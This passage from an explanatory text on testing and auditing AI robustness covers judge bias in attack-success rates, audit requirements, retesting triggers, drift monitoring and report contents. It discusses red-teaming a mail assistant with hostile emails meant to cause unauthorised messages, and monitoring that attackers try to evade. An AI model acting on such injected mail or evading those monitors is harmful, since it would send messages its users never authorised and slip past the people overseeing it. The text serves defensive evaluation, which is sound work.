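The second fault can occur even when both models take the same test. Suppose 3% of attacks succeed against each of two models, and an automated judge recognises 90% of the successes. Model A refuses briefly, and the judge mistakes 1% of its refusals for successes. Model B quotes the hostile text when it refuses, and the judge mistakes 5% of its refusals for successes. The reported rates are then 3.7% and 7.6%, although the models are equally resistant. People have to check a sample of the judge's decisions for both models to catch this.

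Chance can also produce a difference. With 6 successes in 300 attempts against one model and 12 in 300 against the other, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.7 to +4.7 percentage points, so the first model may not be better.

To compare two systems fairly, testers should use the same attacker goals, tools, permissions and budget for each, and put equal effort into developing attacks against each. They should also define success the same way and count the same unit, either attempts or scenarios. Published rates rarely meet all these conditions, so a buyer with an important decision to make should commission one test of both systems.

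### How an auditor weighs the evidence

An auditor judges whether a tester's results support the claim. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) sets out what this judgement needs.

Deciding whether a system passes starts with the auditor's access, which limits what they can conclude. Besides black-box or white-box access to the model, an auditor may have "outside-the-box" access to code, data, documents and the developer's own test results. An auditor who can only write to the mail assistant may find that it resists hostile mail, but cannot say much about where its training data came from. Owotogbe and colleagues want auditors to state what they could not inspect and how this restricts their conclusions.

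They also want it to state who chose the auditor, who pays, and whether the auditor helped build the system. An outside auditor is usually more independent, while an internal one knows the system better. An internal team could run most of the tests, and an outside auditor could repeat a random selection, including some that the developer did not expect.

To judge coverage, the auditor can look for a test that matches each part of the claim. The sign reader's results include 100 images from the heaviest rain, but perhaps only four of these show electronic signs. The claim covers electronic signs, and four images are almost no evidence about them. A report should list such gaps. If it lists no limits at all, the auditor has reason to look more closely at the rest.

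Testing a safeguard gives stronger evidence than confirming that it exists. In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) turn the Act's duties into a list of checks, divided into controls, such as procedures and documents, and tests of how the system behaves. For Article 15, the tests include stress testing, drift detection, fault injection and red teaming, while the controls include back-up components and a way to hand over to a person. The list is useful for planning, but some entries cover only whether a test took place. An auditor who confirms that the developer carried out red teaming still has to find out what the attackers achieved.

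### The study by Owotogbe and colleagues

Owotogbe and colleagues selected 74 papers from 2,890 search results and used them to derive 43 requirements that any method of auditing robustness should meet, from clear terminology to protected logs. They then asked 128 practitioners to rate each requirement. About 81% of the 5,504 ratings expressed agreement, and every requirement had at least 72% agreement. Two respondents pointed out that the list neglected models, data and services from outside suppliers, so the researchers added a 44th requirement, which nobody has rated.

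The written comments are more informative than the ratings. Respondents wanted common terms and reporting rules, but they did not want any single tool or method to be compulsory. They also asked that audits state what they do not cover. One respondent warned against overburdening low-risk systems, and another objected to human oversight that amounts to rubber-stamping.

The high agreement is only modest evidence for the requirements. The team invited 1,720 people and received 143 responses, and people who care about robustness were probably more likely to answer. Of the 128 whose answers counted, 40% had less than a year's experience of assessing or auditing robustness, and 57% were aged 18 to 24. It is also easy to agree that an audit should document its limits. Respondents supported nearly everything, so the ratings are little help to an auditor who has time for only half the list. The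 consulting firm Deloitte provided some of the funding, though Owotogbe and colleagues state that it had no role in the study. They also say that nobody has yet shown that audits based on these requirements are better. They suggest giving several auditors the same system and comparing their conclusions, which would be a good next test.

### When results conflict

Suppose a second team repeats the heavy-rain test, and the sign reader gets only 894 of 1,000 signs right. The 3.6-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Before averaging the results, the tester should compare the conditions of the two tests.

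| Rain per hour | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 mm | 576 of 600 | 384 of 400 |
| 20 to 35 mm | 276 of 300 | 276 of 300 |
| 35 to 50 mm | 78 of 100 | 234 of 300 |

The two teams measured the same accuracy in each row. The second team had more very heavy rain, so the two tests don't conflict. The tester can combine the rows, weighting each by its share of the rain in the claim.

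Testers should not average attack results from different teams. If one team has no success in 300 emails and another has nine in 100, the combined rate of 2.3% describes neither team's result. The nine successes show that a weakness exists, even though the first team did not find it in 300 attempts. The tester should reproduce the nine attacks, check that both teams tested the same version with the same budget, and then base the verdict on the stronger attack.

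When results from different kinds of test disagree, the test that most closely matches the claim should count most. For example, field recordings of the complete sign reader should count more than tests that add artificial rain to stored pictures. If a verifier has "proved" that no small change to an image fools the model, but someone produces a changed image that does, the tester can run that image on the exact model file. If the change is within the proved limit and the model misreads the image, the proof is wrong or applies to a different file.

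### Why one combined score misleads

Managers may ask for a single robustness score. This example compares two versions of the sign reader, with results in per cent and, for simplicity, no statistical uncertainty.

| | Required | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs read correctly in heavy rain | 92 | 94 | 99 |
| Altered signs read correctly | 85 | 88 | 75 |
| Camera faults detected in time | 90 | 91 | 99 |
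| Average | – | 91 | 91 |

Both versions score 91, but only version A meets all three requirements. Version B's excellent result in the rain doesn't protect a driver when a sign has been altered. Different weights would change the ranking even if the systems stayed the same. The verdict should therefore list each claim separately, and the system passes only if it meets every one.

Someone with the authority to decide must still choose what to do next. The developer might release version B only on test tracks, or add a map check and test again. Owotogbe and colleagues want organisations to decide in advance who can approve continued use when a problem remains.

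### What must trigger a new test

A result applies to the version the team tested. Schweighofer and colleagues point out that changing a certified model invalidates its statistical guarantee, because it covered only the old parameters. Other changes can undermine a result even if the model stays the same.

| Event | What to repeat at least |
|---|---|
| Model update, including one by the provider of a rented model | The baseline and every claim |
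| New tool or permission | Attempts at forbidden actions, and prompt injection through the new tool |
| Changed data | Poisoning checks for new training data, and disturbance tests for new kinds of input |
| New attack, in a publication or in use | That attack, adapted to the system, and close variants |
| Incident or near miss | The original failure after the repair, and similar failures elsewhere |
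| Changed defence or settings | Attacks on the defence, and ordinary tasks |

Retesting after every minor change would cost too much, and practitioners in the study by Owotogbe and colleagues warned against it. The developer can ask which claims a change could affect. Changing the colour of the mail assistant's buttons affects no claims, unless one of the buttons approves messages. A new program for resizing camera images affects nearly all the sign reader's claims. It also makes sense for test results to expire after a set period, such as a year, because attackers' methods improve even if nobody reports a new one.

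Updates to a rented model are easy to miss. The mail assistant's developer could run the same 50 tasks every night and look for a sudden change in the answers. A fixed set is suitable because the developer is using it to detect changes, not to prove quality.

### Watching for drift

Conditions can also change gradually, with no event to trigger a test. The most direct way to detect this is to keep measuring accuracy. Suppose the sign reader is right 98% of the time in ordinary use, and staff check 200 random images a month. They would expect about four errors. If they set the alarm at nine or more errors, they would get a false alarm in about 2% of months. If accuracy drops to 95%, the chance of an alarm is about two-thirds in the first month and 89% within two months.

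Correct answers can be expensive to obtain, so Schweighofer and colleagues suggest also monitoring the inputs. A neural network reduces each image to a short list of numbers, and statistical tests compare the recent values with those from the original test data. The tests need strict limits, since a daily check with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 18 false alarms a year.

There is a mathematical reason why monitoring the inputs helps. If p is the old distribution of inputs and q the new one, then:

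|error under p − error under q| ≤ d(p, q)

Here d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q assign to any set of inputs. Suppose 10% of the signs on the road are now of a kind that was absent before, and the mix of the others is unchanged. The distance is then 0.1, so the error rate can rise by at most ten percentage points. It may not rise at all if the reader handles the new signs well. After an alarm, staff therefore label a small recent sample to check whether the shift has raised the error rate.

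The formula assumes that the correct answer to each input stays the same. If a new law lowers the speed limit implied by a town-entry sign from 50 to 30, the pictures look the same as before, so the input monitor detects no change, but the old answer is now wrong. Only a comparison with up-to-date correct answers would reveal the error.

Monitoring is less reliable against attackers, because they try to make their activity look ordinary. The mail assistant's developer can watch for blocked actions, unusual recipients and sudden changes in the number of messages sent. If a month passes without an alarm, there may have been no attacks, or the monitoring may have missed them. To reconstruct an incident, staff need logs of the inputs, outputs, model version and settings. Those logs contain private mail, so the developer has to protect them and set a date for deleting them.

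### What a usable test report contains

Of the requirements in the survey by Owotogbe and colleagues, documenting risks, evidence and conclusions was among the most popular, with 87% agreement. For the two example systems, a report would need at least the following:

- the full claim, the date when the team fixed it, and any later changes with reasons
- the version and settings of every component, and which components the test left out
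- who ran the test, who paid for it, what experience they had and what they could inspect
- how the team chose the test data, and how it kept them separate from the training data
- the assumed attacker, the kinds of attack tried, the effort spent and the budget at which the system first failed
- the baseline and all results as counts, with the unit, the confidence bounds and the subgroups
- unresolved problems, the person who accepted them, and the events that require a new test

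The conclusion can be short if it keeps to what the team tested. For the sign reader, it might read:

> The complete sign reader displayed the correct limit for 930 of 1,000 signs in natural rain of 10 to 50 mm an hour. The lower bound on its accuracy is 91.7% and the claim requires 92%, so the claim is not established. Above 35 mm an hour, it displayed the correct limit for 78 of 100 signs.

For the mail assistant:

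> None of 300 hostile mails led to an unauthorised message. The testers knew the defences and used up to 500 practice drafts per mail. For mails developed this way, the upper bound on the success rate is just under 1%. With 2,000 drafts, the testers succeeded in one of 20 further scenarios. They did not test the model provider's servers or training data.

The report should describe successful attacks by type and result. The exact text of the hostile emails should be kept in a separate file with restricted access, because an auditor needs it to repeat the test but an attacker could use it unchanged.
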